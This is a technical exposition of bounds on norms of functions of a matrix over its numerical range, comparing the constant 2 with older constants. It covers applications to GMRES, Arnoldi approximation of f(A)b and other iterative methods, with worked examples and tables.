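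Like Jin, Luo used GPT-5.6 Sol, and he credits it with substantive contributions to finding both arguments and with large parts of the Lean code. He wrote a separate Lean development for each proof. Both developments prove the same formal statement, which covers polynomials and rational functions of finite matrices, and Lean's kernel accepts both with only its three standard axioms. The formal proofs do not follow the written ones line by line, and they do not cover infinite-dimensional operators or matrix-valued functions.

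Jin's public repository also contains a Lean proof. Luo's two developments reuse its basic material on numerical ranges, functions of a matrix and contour integrals, but not its theorem with the constant 2. For the second proof, Luo also ran an automated search through all its dependencies to check that it used neither Jin's main argument nor Luo's first proof. The shared material does not weaken the check of the reasoning, because Lean's kernel verifies all of it. A reader still has to compare only the definitions with the mathematics by eye, since Lean would also accept a correct proof about a wrongly defined numerical range.

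## Norms of functions of a matrix: where the new bound helps and where older bounds are better

Software rarely evaluates f(A) exactly. It replaces f with a polynomial or rational function p that is cheaper to apply to a matrix, and the user then needs to know how far p(A) is from f(A). If f is holomorphic on a neighbourhood of W(A) and p has no poles there, the theorem applies to the difference f − p and gives

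‖f(A) − p(A)‖ ≤ 2 · max |f(z) − p(z)|, with the maximum over all z in W(A).

The right side is the error of an ordinary approximation problem in the plane. The true error is at least the largest value of |f − p| at the eigenvalues of A. If A is normal and |f − p| is largest at an eigenvalue, the bound is exactly twice the true error.

### Approximating the exponential

Let W(A) lie in the unit disk, and let p(z) = 1 + z + z²/2 + ⋯ + z⁵/120 be the degree-5 Taylor polynomial of e^z. On the disk, the remainder e^z − p(z) is largest in absolute value at z = 1, where it is about 0.00162. The new bound, with constant 2, therefore shows that e^A and p(A) differ by at most about 0.0032 in norm. The earlier constants 1 + √2 and 11.08 give bounds of about 0.0039 and 0.018.

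An error nearly this large occurs for the 7×7 matrix A with entries √2, 1, 1, 1, 1, √2 just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its numerical range is the unit disk, the only nonzero entry of A⁶ is 2, and A⁷ = 0. The error is therefore A⁶/720, which has norm 1/360, or about 0.0028.

Still, adding one more term of the series lowers the bound more than the better constant does. At degree 6 the scalar error falls to 0.00023, so even the older constant of 11.08 gives a bound of 0.0025, which is smaller than the new theorem's bound at degree 5.

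The figure 0.0032 was also available long before 2026. Badea and Beckermann (2013), in *Spectral Sets*, list the disk of radius w(A) around 0 as a 2-spectral set for every A, which follows from work by Okubo and Ando in 1975. Even that result isn't needed here, because no power of A has norm above 2, so bounding the remaining terms one by one and adding the bounds also gives 0.0032.

One would expect the theorem to help more when W(A) is not a disk. Suppose W(A) is the filled ellipse with foci ±1 and semi-axes 1.017 and 0.183. Taylor polynomials suit a disk better than a thin ellipse. The Chebyshev expansion of e^z, cut off at degree 5, has a scalar error of 0.000081 on this ellipse, about 20 times smaller than Taylor's. The matrix error is then at most 0.00016 with the constant 2, and 0.00020 with 1 + √2.

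But an older bound is slightly better here too. Every convex region has its own Faber polynomials, which play the role that powers of z play on a disk. For this ellipse they are the Chebyshev polynomials, up to scaling. Badea and Beckermann include a 2009 bound by Beckermann and Reichel. It states that truncating the Faber series of f gives a matrix error of at most twice the sum of the absolute values of the dropped coefficients. For this ellipse the bound is 0.00015.

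The theorem's advantage is that it applies however p was obtained. A polynomial from interpolation, least squares or the steps of an iterative method, or a rational function from a fitting routine, may not come from a convenient series, but one can still compute its largest error on W(A). For such a p, the best general factor was 1 + √2 until July 2026. The factor can be lower for special regions. Putinar and Tsikalas (2026), in *A general framework for universal bounds on the analytic functional calculus*, prove a factor of √2 when W(A) lies in a right-angled sector and the maximum is taken over the whole sector.

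### Resolvents, exponentials and powers

Some of the most common functions have had their own bounds in terms of W(A) for decades, and the theorem does not improve on them.

For the resolvent, the bound is

‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖ ≤ 1/dist(z, W(A)),

where dist is the distance from z to the nearest point of W(A). If x has length 1, then ‖(zI − A)x‖ is at least |x*(zI − A)x| = |z − x*Ax|, which is at least that distance. So zI − A shrinks no vector by more than this factor, and its inverse stretches none by more than the reciprocal. Embree (2022), in *How Descriptive are GMRES Convergence Bounds?*, traces an equivalent statement to Stone in 1932. The new theorem gives 2/dist(z, W(A)), which is twice as large.

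For the exponential, let ω be the largest real part of a point of W(A). Then

‖e^(tA)‖ ≤ e^(tω) for all t ≥ 0.

If y′ = Ay, the derivative of ‖y‖² is 2 Re(y*Ay), which is at most 2ω‖y‖², where ω is the largest real part of any point in W(A). Therefore ‖e^(tA)‖ ≤ e^(tω) for t ≥ 0. The right side is the maximum of |e^(tz)| on W(A), so this is Crouzeix's inequality for the exponential with 1 in place of 2. The bound also gives the exact initial growth rate, because ω is the slope of ‖e^(tA)‖ at t = 0.

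Any half-plane that contains W(A) is a spectral set for A with constant 1, as Badea and Beckermann note. A function therefore has the constant 1 if it is no larger on some such half-plane than on W(A) itself. The exponential and the resolvent both meet this condition. The size of e^(tz) depends only on the real part of z, so its maximum on W(A) is also its maximum on the half-plane to the left of ω. For the resolvent, the line through the point of W(A) nearest to z, perpendicular to the segment joining the two points, has all of W(A) on its far side from z because W(A) is convex. On that side, 1/|z − ζ| is largest at the nearest point.

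Powers do need the constant 2, but they have had it since the 1960s, through the bound ‖Aⁿ‖ ≤ 2w(A)ⁿ. It rests on Berger's power inequality, w(Aⁿ) ≤ w(A)ⁿ, which has a short proof by averaging. Scale A so that w(A) = 1. Then I − ζA has positive definite real part for every |ζ| < 1, and so does its inverse. Let ωₖ run over the n complex numbers with ωₖⁿ = 1. The identity

(I − ζⁿAⁿ)⁻¹ = (1/n) Σ (I − ωₖζA)⁻¹

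makes the left side an average of matrices with positive definite real part. Hence I − ζⁿAⁿ has positive definite real part as well, for every |ζ| < 1, which means that w(Aⁿ) ≤ 1. The new theorem gives 2w(A)ⁿ again. The 7×7 matrix above has w(A) = 1 and ‖A⁶‖ = 2, so for n = 6 nothing smaller is possible.

### Bounds from eigenvectors and from the Cauchy integral

Two other bounds apply to general functions and do not use W(A). One is the eigenvector bound, κ(X) times the largest value of |f| at the eigenvalues of A, which gives no bound if A lacks a full set of eigenvectors.

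The other comes from taking norms inside the Cauchy integral for f(A). For any region Ω with the eigenvalues in its interior,

‖f(A)‖ ≤ K · max |f| on Ω, with K = (1/2π) ∮ ‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖ |dz| around the boundary of Ω.

A common choice for Ω is the ε-pseudospectrum, the set where the resolvent norm exceeds 1/ε. It consists of the eigenvalues of all matrices A + E with ‖E‖ < ε. The resolvent norm is 1/ε on its boundary, so K is the boundary's length divided by 2πε.

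On W(A) itself, the Cauchy constant K is worse than 2. For the extremal matrix (0 2; 0 0), the resolvent norm is 1 + √2 everywhere on the unit circle, so K = 1 + √2, which coincidentally equals the 2017 constant. For a normal matrix with eigenvalues at the corners of W(A), the integral diverges. Enlarging W(A) by a margin ε and using the resolvent bound 1/ε on the new boundary gives K ≤ 1 + L/(2πε), where L is the perimeter of W(A). Reducing this bound to 2 requires a margin of L/(2π), which doubles the radius if W(A) is the unit disk. In the Taylor example, the best margin gives an error bound of 0.029, nine times the theorem's bound.

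The Cauchy integral has a different advantage: its contour may run inside W(A), wherever the resolvent is moderate. A family of 2×2 matrices that Badea and Beckermann use as an example shows the effect. For ρ > 1, let

A = (1 ρ−1/ρ; 0 −1).

The eigenvalues are 1 and −1, the eigenvector condition number is ρ, and W(A) is an ellipse that extends to (ρ + 1/ρ)/2 along the real axis. Because A² = I, the exponential is e^(tA) = cosh(t)·I + sinh(t)·A, so we can compare every bound with the exact norm. The table gives the values for ρ = 1000, with the constant 1 in the column for W(A) and the Cauchy integral taken over the best circle around 0.

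| t | True norm | Bound from W(A) | Eigenvector bound | Cauchy integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1,001 | 3.89 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 7·10¹⁰ | 1,051 | 136 |
| 2 | 3,627 | 2·10⁴³⁴ | 7,389 | 10,600 |

At very short times, the bound from W(A) is almost exact. Once t is several times 1/ρ, it becomes far too large, and the Cauchy integral gives the best of the three bounds. On a circle of radius r between 1 and ρ, the resolvent norm is about ρ/r², so the Cauchy bound is about e^(rt)·ρ/r. It is smallest at r = 1/t, where it equals eρt, which exceeds the true norm of about ρt only by a factor of about e. As t approaches 1, the best circle gets close to the eigenvalues, and the eigenvector bound becomes the smallest of the three.

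That last advantage is small, because using two tiny circles, one around each eigenvalue, lowers the Cauchy bound at t = 2 to almost exactly 7,389. Embree also gives a sharper bound, the sum over the eigenvalues λ of |f(λ)| times the condition number of λ. Both condition numbers are about 500 here, and the bound is 3,762, within 4 per cent of the true norm. Subtracting a multiple of I from A multiplies the true norm and all these bounds by the same factor, so the ranking is the same for systems that decay.

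The improvement to 2 also matters in the first row, if one ignores the special bound for the exponential. With the constant 1 + √2, W(A) would give a bound of 3.98, which is worse than the 3.89 from the Cauchy circle. The constant 2 lowers the W(A) bound to 3.30.

### Tests on larger matrices

For larger matrices, Greenbaum and Wellen computed both kinds of constant for the same regions in *Comparison of Some Bounds on Norms of Functions of a Matrix* (2023). Most of these regions are smaller than W(A), so neither the old nor the new theorem applies to them directly. Greenbaum and Wellen used a formula that Crouzeix and Greenbaum derived in 2019 to extend the double-layer argument to other regions. Where possible, they also searched numerically for the function f with the largest ‖f(A)‖. Such a search gives a lower bound on the best constant, and they believe it found the best constant itself.

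| Matrix | Region | 2019 formula | Cauchy integral | Numerical search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem of Tuesday Lake, Wisconsin | part of W(A) in the left half-plane | 2.66 | 3.72 | 1.95 |
| transient_demo, size 20 | part of W(A) in the left half-plane | 40.13 | 27.95 | 21.54 |
| transient_demo, size 20 | part of W(A) in the unit disk | 70.44 | 36.03 | 21.06 |
| Grcar matrix, size 32 | 0.001-pseudospectrum | 4,200 | 2,120 | none |
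| Random matrix with three separate blocks | W(A) without two disks | 4.19 | 11.88 | none |

In the left half-plane |e^(tz)| ≤ 1 for t ≥ 0, so the constants in the first two rows limit how far ‖e^(tA)‖ can rise before it decays. For transient_demo, a test matrix from the EigTool software package, the actual peak is 16.61. The constant in the third row similarly limits the norms of powers, which peak at 20.72. The 2019 formula gives the better bound for the lake model and for the matrix with separate blocks. For the strongly non-normal test matrices, the plain Cauchy integral gives a bound that is better by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

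Greenbaum and Wellen give a partial explanation. Inside W(A) the double-layer kernel is no longer positive, so a multiple of the identity has to be added to make it positive. The size of this correction depends on how far the numerical range of the resolvent, suitably rotated, extends into the left half-plane. Near an ill-conditioned eigenvalue the resolvent is almost a rank-one matrix σuv*, where u and v are nearly orthogonal unit vectors. Its numerical range is then nearly a disk of radius σ/2 around 0, which extends equally far in every direction. The correction at each boundary point is therefore about ‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖/2π, the same quantity that is integrated in the Cauchy bound. The 2019 formula counted this correction twice.

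The proof of the conjecture also led to an improvement in this formula. In *Update to: Spectral sets*, Crouzeix and Greenbaum (2026) use the lemma of Lorist and Schwenninger to derive a version that includes the correction only once. With the same data, the constant falls from 2.66 to about 2.1 for the lake model and from 70.44 to about 36 for transient_demo, where the Cauchy integral gives about the same value. Crouzeix and Greenbaum do not expect further improvement for such matrices. In the limiting case of a rank-one resolvent with orthogonal u and v, their new constant is 2 plus the Cauchy constant, which they call "not helpful".

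### When W(A) is too large for any constant

In the middle row of the table for ρ = 1000, the bound from W(A) is more than a billion times too large. A smaller constant would not change this, because the maximum of |f| on W(A) is far larger than ‖f(A)‖, as it was for the high powers of the matrix (0.9 100; 0 0.8).

One reason the new bound can be poor, even for normal matrices, is that the numerical range W(A) is convex. The diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1 is its own inverse, so its inverse also has norm 1. But its numerical range is the segment from −1 to 1, which contains 0, where 1/z is infinite. In general, if A consists of separate diagonal blocks, the numerical ranges of the blocks are enough to bound f(A), but W(A) also includes the points between them. One could use the blocks directly if they were known, but a change of orthonormal basis can hide them, and Greenbaum and Wellen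 point out that finding them again is NP-hard.

The other cause is that a few bad eigenvectors can enlarge W(A) for the whole matrix. If A is block diagonal, with one block (0.9 100; 0 0.8) and the other a large symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 1 and 2, then W(A) is nearly a disk of radius 50, however large the second block is. The polynomial p(z) = (z − 0.9)(z − 0.8) is zero on the first block and at most 1.32 on the eigenvalues of the second, so ‖p(A)‖ ≤ 1.32, while the theorem's upper bound is about 5,000.

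Embree's remedy is to divide the eigenvalues into groups and to treat each group's invariant subspace on its own. Let Pⱼ be the spectral projector for group j, the matrix that keeps the part of a vector in that subspace and removes the parts in the others. Let Aⱼ be the matrix of A on the subspace in an orthonormal basis. With the new constant in place of his 1 + √2, his bound becomes

‖f(A)‖ ≤ 2 · Σ ‖Pⱼ‖ · max |f| on W(Aⱼ), summed over the groups.

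In the last example, we can put the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8 each in a group of its own. Their projectors have norm about 1,000, but their numerical ranges are single points where p is zero, so they contribute nothing. The symmetric block contributes 2·1.32, and the bound falls from about 5,000 to 2.64. For most other functions, the two large projector norms would count in full. A matrix with only one eigenvalue, such as (0 2; 0 0), has no groups to separate, so we can get a smaller region only by cutting pieces out of W(A).

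## Error bounds for iterative methods in numerical linear algebra

The bounds so far apply to a function or polynomial given in advance, but many iterative methods determine the polynomial during the computation, and it changes with the starting vector. The theorem still helps because such a method does at least as well as any fixed polynomial of the same degree, so we can compare it with a polynomial that is easy to bound on W(A).

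### Krylov methods

Suppose A has a million rows with only a few nonzero entries in each. Solving Ax = b by elimination may need too much memory, because elimination turns many of the zeros into nonzero numbers. But multiplying a vector by A takes little computation, and Krylov methods use A only for such products. From a starting vector v they compute Av, A²v and so on. After k − 1 products they can form any linear combination of v, Av, …, Aᵏ⁻¹v. These combinations make up the Krylov space, and each has the form q(A)v, where q is a polynomial of degree at most k − 1.

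GMRES, the method of Saad and Schultz for linear systems, starts from a guess x₀ with residual r₀ = b − Ax₀. After k steps its approximation is x_k = x₀ + q(A)r₀, with q of degree at most k − 1. The new residual is

r_k = b − Ax_k = r₀ − Aq(A)r₀ = p(A)r₀, with p(z) = 1 − z·q(z).

So p has degree at most k and p(0) = 1, and every polynomial with these two properties comes from some q. GMRES finds the x_k with the shortest residual, so ‖r_k‖ is the minimum of ‖p(A)r₀‖ over all such p. GMRES finds this x_k by building an orthonormal basis of the Krylov space and solving a small least-squares problem, without computing p.

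### The GMRES bound

For any p with p(0) = 1, the length of p(A)r₀ is at most ‖p(A)‖·‖r₀‖, and the theorem bounds ‖p(A)‖ by twice the maximum of |p| on W(A). With the best p, this gives

‖r_k‖/‖r₀‖ ≤ 2 · min over p of max |p(z)|, with z in W(A), deg p ≤ k and p(0) = 1.

Crouzeix and Greenbaum give the bound in this form in their September 2026 update. Embree gives the same bound with the constant 1 + √2. The right side does not depend on r₀, so the bound must hold even for the worst starting residual. Embree mentions an example by Toh in which no starting residual comes close to the minimum of ‖p(A)‖, but such matrices seem to be rare in practice.

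When W(A) is a disk with centre c and radius ρ < |c|, the polynomial (1 − z/c)ᵏ attains the minimum. It equals 1 at the origin, and its largest absolute value on the disk is γᵏ, where γ = ρ/|c|, so the GMRES bound is 2γᵏ.

A shifted version of the extremal 2×2 matrix nearly attains the GMRES bound with constant 2. Let A = (1 2γ; 0 1), whose numerical range is the disk of radius γ around 1, and take r₀ = (γ, −1). Then Ar₀ = (−γ, −1). After one GMRES step, the residual is the part of r₀ perpendicular to Ar₀, and its length is 2γ/(1 + γ²) times that of r₀. For γ = 0.1 this factor is 0.198, while the bound is 0.200 with the new constant and 0.241 with 1 + √2. The factor divided by γ is 2/(1 + γ²), which tends to 2 as γ tends to 0, so no constant below 2 would work in the GMRES bound for all matrices.

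### How many steps the new constant saves

Suppose the polynomial factor shrinks like γᵏ. With a constant C, the bound falls to a tolerance ε after ln(C/ε)/ln(1/γ) steps. Lowering C from 1 + √2 to 2 therefore saves

ln(1.207)/ln(1/γ) ≈ 0.188/ln(1/γ) steps.

The table gives the number of steps for a tolerance of 10⁻⁸.

| γ | Constant 11.08 | Constant 1 + √2 | Constant 2 | Saved since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
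| 0.5 | 30.0 | 27.8 | 27.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 197.7 | 183.2 | 181.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 2,072 | 1,921 | 1,902 | 19 |

At this tolerance, the new constant reduces the number of steps predicted before running the program by about 1 per cent for every γ. The algorithm and the rate γ do not change. Programs usually stop when the computed residual is small enough, so they would not stop any earlier.

Even for the prediction, knowing γ accurately matters more than improving the constant. If γ is 0.899 instead of 0.900, the bound with the old constant gives only 181.3 steps. But γ depends on W(A), which is hard to find for a large matrix. *Error bounds for the approximation of matrix functions with rational Krylov methods* (2023) restricts one of its bounds to symmetric matrices for this reason.

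The constant matters more when GMRES restarts. The method stores one more basis vector at each step, so many programs discard the basis after a fixed number of steps and restart from the current residual. Each cycle then contributes its own factor C to the bound. With γ = 0.9 and a restart every 20 steps, the bound guarantees that each cycle multiplies the residual norm by at most 0.294 with the constant 1 + √2 and 0.243 with the constant 2. It therefore guarantees a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ after 16 cycles in the first case and 14 in the second, a difference of 40 steps.

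### An older bound with the constant 2

For GMRES, however, a bound that Bernhard Beckermann proved in 2005 already gave nearly all of this. It uses the Faber polynomials of a convex region E that contains W(A). Let φ be the conformal map from the outside of E to the outside of the unit disk that sends infinity to infinity. The nth Faber polynomial Fₙ is the polynomial part of the expansion of φⁿ in powers of z near infinity. If E is a disk with centre c and radius ρ, then Fₙ(z) = ((z − c)/ρ)ⁿ.

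Beckermann and Crouzeix (2013), in *Faber polynomials of matrices for non-convex sets*, repeat the short proof that ‖Fₙ(A)‖ ≤ 2. It starts from the double-layer kernel P on the boundary of E and the formula

Fₙ(A) = ∫ φ(σ)ⁿ P(σ) ds, for n ≥ 1.

P is the sum of a resolvent term and its adjoint. Integrating φⁿ against the resolvent term gives the same result as integrating Fₙ, because Fₙ − φⁿ is holomorphic outside E and tends to zero at infinity. By Cauchy's formula, that result is Fₙ(A). The integral of φⁿ against the adjoint term is zero. Since |φ| = 1 on the boundary, the conjugate of φⁿ is φ⁻ⁿ there, so the adjoint of this integral is the integral of φ⁻ⁿ times the resolvent. That product is holomorphic outside E and decays fast enough for the integral to vanish. The integral of φⁿ against P is therefore Fₙ(A), and its norm is at most 2 because P is positive and integrates to 2I, and φⁿ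 has absolute value 1 on the boundary.

This is much easier to prove than the full theorem because it does not involve the correction g(A), which took most of the work in the 2017 and 2026 proofs. The formula also gives a better bound for Fₙ than the theorem does. The largest value of |Fₙ| on E lies between 1 and 2, so the theorem gives a bound between 2 and 4.

To apply this to GMRES, take p = F_k/F_k(0), which is 1 at the origin. Provided that 0 lies outside E, with γ = 1/|φ(0)|,

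‖r_k‖/‖r₀‖ ≤ 2/|F_k(0)| ≤ 2γᵏ/(1 − γᵏ⁺¹).

Beckermann and Crouzeix also note that no polynomial of degree k with p(0) = 1 has a maximum below γᵏ on E. With E = W(A), the new theorem's GMRES bound is therefore at least 2γᵏ and can improve on the Faber bound by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γᵏ⁺¹). For γ = 0.9, this factor is 1.46 at step 10 and 1.005 at step 50, and by step 182 the two bounds agree to eight digits. The table's saving of 1.8 steps applies only in comparison with the general theorem of 2017.

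For ellipses, the bound ‖Fₙ(A)‖ ≤ 2 dates to Eiermann's work in 1993. If W(A) is a disk, Okubo and Ando's 1975 result gives the constant 2 for every polynomial. So if the numerical range in the restarted example above is a disk, the better cycle count already followed from that result. The new theorem extends the constant 2 to any polynomial on any convex region. For GMRES, this can help in the first few steps, when the best polynomial may be noticeably better than the Faber polynomial.

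A better description of the region can help far more. Let d be the smallest real part of a point of W(A), and suppose d is positive. Howard Elman's bound of 1982 uses only d and the norm of A. For a real matrix, its rate is the sine of the angle whose cosine is d/‖A‖. One can instead enclose W(A) in the part of the disk |z| ≤ w(A) where the real part is at least d. For this region, Badea and Beckermann give the rate

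γ = 2 sin(β/(4 − 2β/π)), with cos β = d/w(A).

If d is half of w(A), then γ is 0.618, while Elman's rate is at least 0.866. The Faber bound guarantees a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ after 40 steps. Elman's bound takes at least 129 steps to guarantee the same tolerance, even though its constant is only 1.

### When 0 lies in W(A)

All these GMRES bounds require 0 to lie outside the region. If W(A) contains 0, the maximum of |p| on W(A) is at least |p(0)| = 1, so the bound is at least 2 for every k. Such a bound is useless because GMRES can always keep its starting guess, and its residual therefore never grows.

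This can happen even for very easy systems. For the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1, W(A) contains 0, but GMRES solves any system with this matrix in at most two steps, because p(z) = 1 − z² vanishes at both eigenvalues. W(A) also contains 0 for every Hermitian matrix with both positive and negative eigenvalues, and for many non-normal matrices whose eigenvalues are all well away from 0.

GMRES can stagnate when 0 lies in W(A). Let A be the n×n matrix that moves the last entry of a vector to the top and every other entry down one place. If r₀ = (1, 0, …, 0), then the vectors Ar₀, …, Aⁿ⁻¹r₀ are all perpendicular to r₀, so the residual does not shrink until step n, when it becomes zero. The eigenvalues of A are equally spaced on the unit circle, and for n ≥ 3 their convex hull, W(A), has 0 in its interior.

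Knowing that W(A) contains 0 is not enough to tell whether GMRES will converge quickly, so one has to use another set. Crouzeix and Greenbaum remove a disk around 0 from W(A), which raises the constant to at most 4. Another GMRES bound uses the q-numerical range, a generalisation of W(A).

The bound can also be far above the true residual when 0 lies outside W(A). Embree points out that a convex set gives no information about how the eigenvalues are distributed inside it. Suppose A is symmetric, with one eigenvalue at 100 and all the others between 1 and 1.1. A polynomial can have one root at 100 and its other roots in the short interval, so GMRES reaches a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ in at most seven steps. W(A) is the whole segment from 1 to 100, so the theorem's bound guarantees that tolerance only after 99 steps, or 100 if the constant is 1 + √2 instead of 2.

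Embree describes another limitation, which affects runs that stagnate at first and then converge quickly, as GMRES does for some convection–diffusion problems. On a convex region the polynomial factor soon settles into a steady rate, and the constant in front is small, so the bound can't stay near 1 for a long time and then fall faster. A bound that holds during the slow phase must therefore underestimate the speed of the later one.

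### Approximating f(A)b

Krylov methods can also approximate f(A)b, for example e^(tA)b, the solution of y′ = Ay at time t, without ever forming the matrix f(A). The Arnoldi method builds an orthonormal basis of the Krylov space of b after m steps and puts the basis vectors into the columns of a matrix V. It then forms the small m×m matrix A_m = V*AV and uses

f(A)b ≈ V f(A_m) V*b.

If f has a singularity near W(A), as √z and log z do when W(A) is close to 0, polynomial approximations to f may converge slowly. The rational Arnoldi method replaces the Krylov space with the space of vectors r(A)b, where r = p/q has a fixed denominator q and p has degree at most m − 1. With suitable poles, r can approximate the behavior of f near the singularity. However, the method must solve a linear system with the matrix A − zI for each pole z.

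Both methods are exact when f is one of the functions that generate the space. For polynomials the reason is the same as in the passage from matrices to operators. One can therefore subtract any such r from f without changing the error, which is

(f − r)(A)b − V (f − r)(A_m) V*b.

Suppose r has no poles in W(A), and let δ be the maximum of |f − r| on W(A). By the theorem, the first term has length at most 2δ‖b‖. The second term needs the theorem for A_m, whose numerical range lies inside W(A), again as in the passage to operators. Multiplying by V leaves lengths unchanged, and multiplying by V* cannot increase them. The second term is therefore at most 2δ‖b‖ as well. Adding the two and choosing the best r gives

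‖f(A)b − V f(A_m) V*b‖ ≤ 4‖b‖ · min over r of max |f − r| on W(A).

Before July 2026 the factor was 2(1 + √2), or about 4.83. If W(A) lies in the unit disk and f is the exponential, the degree-5 Taylor polynomial has an error of at most 0.00162 on W(A). After six Arnoldi steps, the error in e^A b is at most 0.0065 times ‖b‖, compared with 0.0078 under the old factor. For a Hermitian matrix each of the two terms has the constant 1, so the factor is only 2. The derivation adds the largest possible sizes of the two terms without showing that both can occur together, so 4 may be larger than necessary for other matrices too.

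A factor of 4 also appears in older bounds that use Faber polynomials. Badea and Beckermann describe a 2009 result in which Beckermann and Reichel replace f with a function on the unit disk whose Taylor coefficients are the Faber coefficients of f (with half the constant term). The Arnoldi error, relative to ‖b‖, is at most 4 times the error of the best polynomial approximation to that function, and so at most 4 times the sum of the absolute values of the Faber coefficients from the mth onwards. There is a similar bound for rational Arnoldi. With f(z) = 1/z, the polynomial version applies to FOM, a method related to GMRES, and bounds its error by 4γᵐ‖b‖/dist(0, E).

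The new bound again has the advantage that r can come from any fitting program. The older bound may well be more convenient for functions whose Faber coefficients are known and decrease quickly, such as the exponential on an ellipse.

Crouzeix and Greenbaum's 2019 paper compares a bound of this type with the actual error for the 100×100 Grcar matrix and the function f(z) = 1/(1 − e^z). This function has a pole at 0, inside W(A), so the paper uses W(A) with a disk around 0 removed. Rational Arnoldi with five poles had an error of 2.7·10⁻⁷ relative to ‖b‖, and the bound was 3.5·10⁻⁵. With Crouzeix and Greenbaum's 2026 constant for this region, the bound falls to 2.2·10⁻⁵, which is still 80 times the error. For a second test matrix, it falls from about 50 to about 30 times the error.

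### Other algorithms with the same constant

Other error bounds contain the constant once or twice, depending on how many functions of a matrix the proof estimates. The table shows the resulting factors. Each factor multiplies the error of an approximation problem on a region of the plane, and the region varies from bound to bound.

| Computation | Factor with 11.08 | With 1 + √2 | With 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
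| GMRES for Ax = b | 11.08 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Arnoldi and rational Arnoldi for f(A)b | 22.2 | 4.83 | 4 |
| Exponential integrators | 22.2 | 4.83 | 4 |
| Updating f(A) after a rank-one change of A | 22.2 | 4.83 | 4 |
| Low-rank solutions of Sylvester equations | 122.8 | 5.83 | 4 |

Exponential integrators are time-stepping methods for equations of the form y′ = Ay + g(t, y). They treat the linear part exactly, and most of their computing time goes to evaluating sums φ₀(A)b₀ + φ₁(A)b₁ + ⋯ + φₛ(A)bₛ, where φ₀ is the exponential and φ_k(A) = Σ Aʲ/(j + k)!, summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …. *Field-of-values analysis of augmented Krylov methods for matrix φ-function actions* (Liu and Schweitzer, 2026), dated a week before Jin's preprint, contains the factor 2(1 + √2), but it is mainly about the region used in the bound. KIOPS, a widely used program for these sums, applies the Arnoldi idea to the exponential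 of a slightly larger matrix K that contains the vectors b₁, …, bₛ as extra columns. If these vectors have large norms, W(K) is very large.

Let A = 0 and s = 1, with b₁ of length 1,000. Then W(K) is a disk of radius 500. The Arnoldi bound stays above 4 times the length of the starting vector for more than 1,300 steps, although K² = 0, so two steps give the exact answer. Liu and Schweitzer compare K with a much larger matrix that does not contain the vectors. They prove that a polynomial in K, applied to the KIOPS starting vector, gives the same result as that polynomial in the larger matrix applied to a corresponding vector. In this example, the numerical range of the larger matrix is a disk of radius ½. The Arnoldi bound for it, with the factor 4, falls below 10⁻⁸ times the length of its starting vector after ten steps. Using the larger matrix therefore improves the bound far more than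 changing the factor from 4.83 to 4.

The choice of region is also the difficulty when one already has f(A) and needs f(A + bc*), where bc* is a matrix of rank one. *Low-rank updates of matrix functions* (2017) approximates the difference f(A + bc*) − f(A) from two Krylov spaces, one built from A and b and the other from A* and c. The difference is the upper right block of f applied to the matrix

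(A bc*; 0 A + bc*),

so the proof uses the numerical range of this double-sized matrix. As for Arnoldi, it needs the constant once for the full matrix and once for its projection. The resulting set can be so much larger than W(A) that the bound explains little, and the paper therefore derives a second bound from resolvent integrals, using only W(A) and W(A + bc*). That bound relies on Beckermann's older constant 2, so the new theorem does not change it.

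Its sequel, *Low-rank updates of matrix functions II* (2020), uses rational Krylov spaces. Its convergence results do not apply when W(A) contains a singularity of f, which is the same obstacle as for GMRES when 0 is in W(A). The standard example is the matrix sign function, which is 1 for eigenvalues to the right of the imaginary axis and −1 for those to the left. If A has eigenvalues on both sides, W(A) crosses the axis, where the function is undefined. For an invertible Hermitian A, writing sign(A) = A(A²)^(−½) avoids this problem. The eigenvalues of A² are all positive, so the singularity of the inverse square root at 0 lies outside W(A²).

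The constant enters squared for the Sylvester equation AX − XB = MN*, where X is the unknown matrix and M and N have only ν columns each. Its special case B = −A* is the Lyapunov equation, which people solve in model reduction, where they replace a large dynamical system by a small one. A full matrix X may be too big to store, so these methods rely on X being close to a matrix of low rank. Beckermann and Townsend (2016), in *On the singular values of matrices with displacement structure*, bound the distance. For a rational function r of degree k, they show that

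X − r(A) X r(B)⁻¹

has rank at most νk. The part that one neglects is r(A) X r(B)⁻¹, so one wants r to be small on W(A) and large on W(B). The theorem bounds ‖r(A)‖ by twice the maximum of |r| on W(A), and ‖r(B)⁻¹‖ by twice the maximum of 1/|r| on W(B). The relative error is therefore at most 4 times the product of these two maxima.

Beckermann and Townsend state the result with a factor K² for any pair of K-spectral sets. For numerical ranges, K² was (1 + √2)² ≈ 5.83 until 2026 and is now 4. If the product of the maxima shrinks like γᵏ, the smaller factor saves twice as many steps as it does for GMRES, or about 3.6 when γ = 0.9. Each step adds ν to the rank, so the guaranteed rank falls by about 3.6ν. The bound is useful only if W(A) and W(B) are disjoint. If they share a point, the product of the maxima is at least 1 for every r, and the bound does not show that X is close to a low-rank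 matrix.

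## Regions with holes: new constants for non-convex sets

When W(A) contains 0, a bound over W(A) is useless for the inverse of A and for GMRES. A smaller region that contains the eigenvalues but leaves out a neighbourhood of 0 would avoid both problems. Cutting a disk out of W(A) can also split it into pieces, which helps when the eigenvalues lie in separate groups.

For an invertible matrix A, a suitable disk around 0 always exists. If λ is an eigenvalue of A, then 1/λ is an eigenvalue of A⁻¹, so |1/λ| is at most w(A⁻¹). The open disk of radius 1/w(A⁻¹) around 0 therefore contains no eigenvalues of A. Removing it makes the region non-convex, so the theorem for W(A) no longer applies. The constant has to increase, but results from 2026 show that the increase is much smaller than the older bounds suggested.

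### A kernel that needs a correction

Let Ω be a bounded region, possibly with holes, that contains the eigenvalues of A. The double-layer kernel P(σ) is positive at a boundary point σ if W(A) lies on the inner side of the tangent line there. At the edge of a hole, W(A) usually lies on both sides of the tangent line, and P(σ) can have negative eigenvalues.

In September 2026, Crouzeix and Greenbaum proved a theorem for this situation. Suppose there is a bounded real function λ on the boundary such that

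N(σ) = P(σ) − λ(σ)I

is positive semidefinite at almost every σ. Since P integrates to 2I, N integrates to ρI, where ρ = 2 − ∫ λ ds is the total mass. Then the closure of Ω is a K-spectral set for A with

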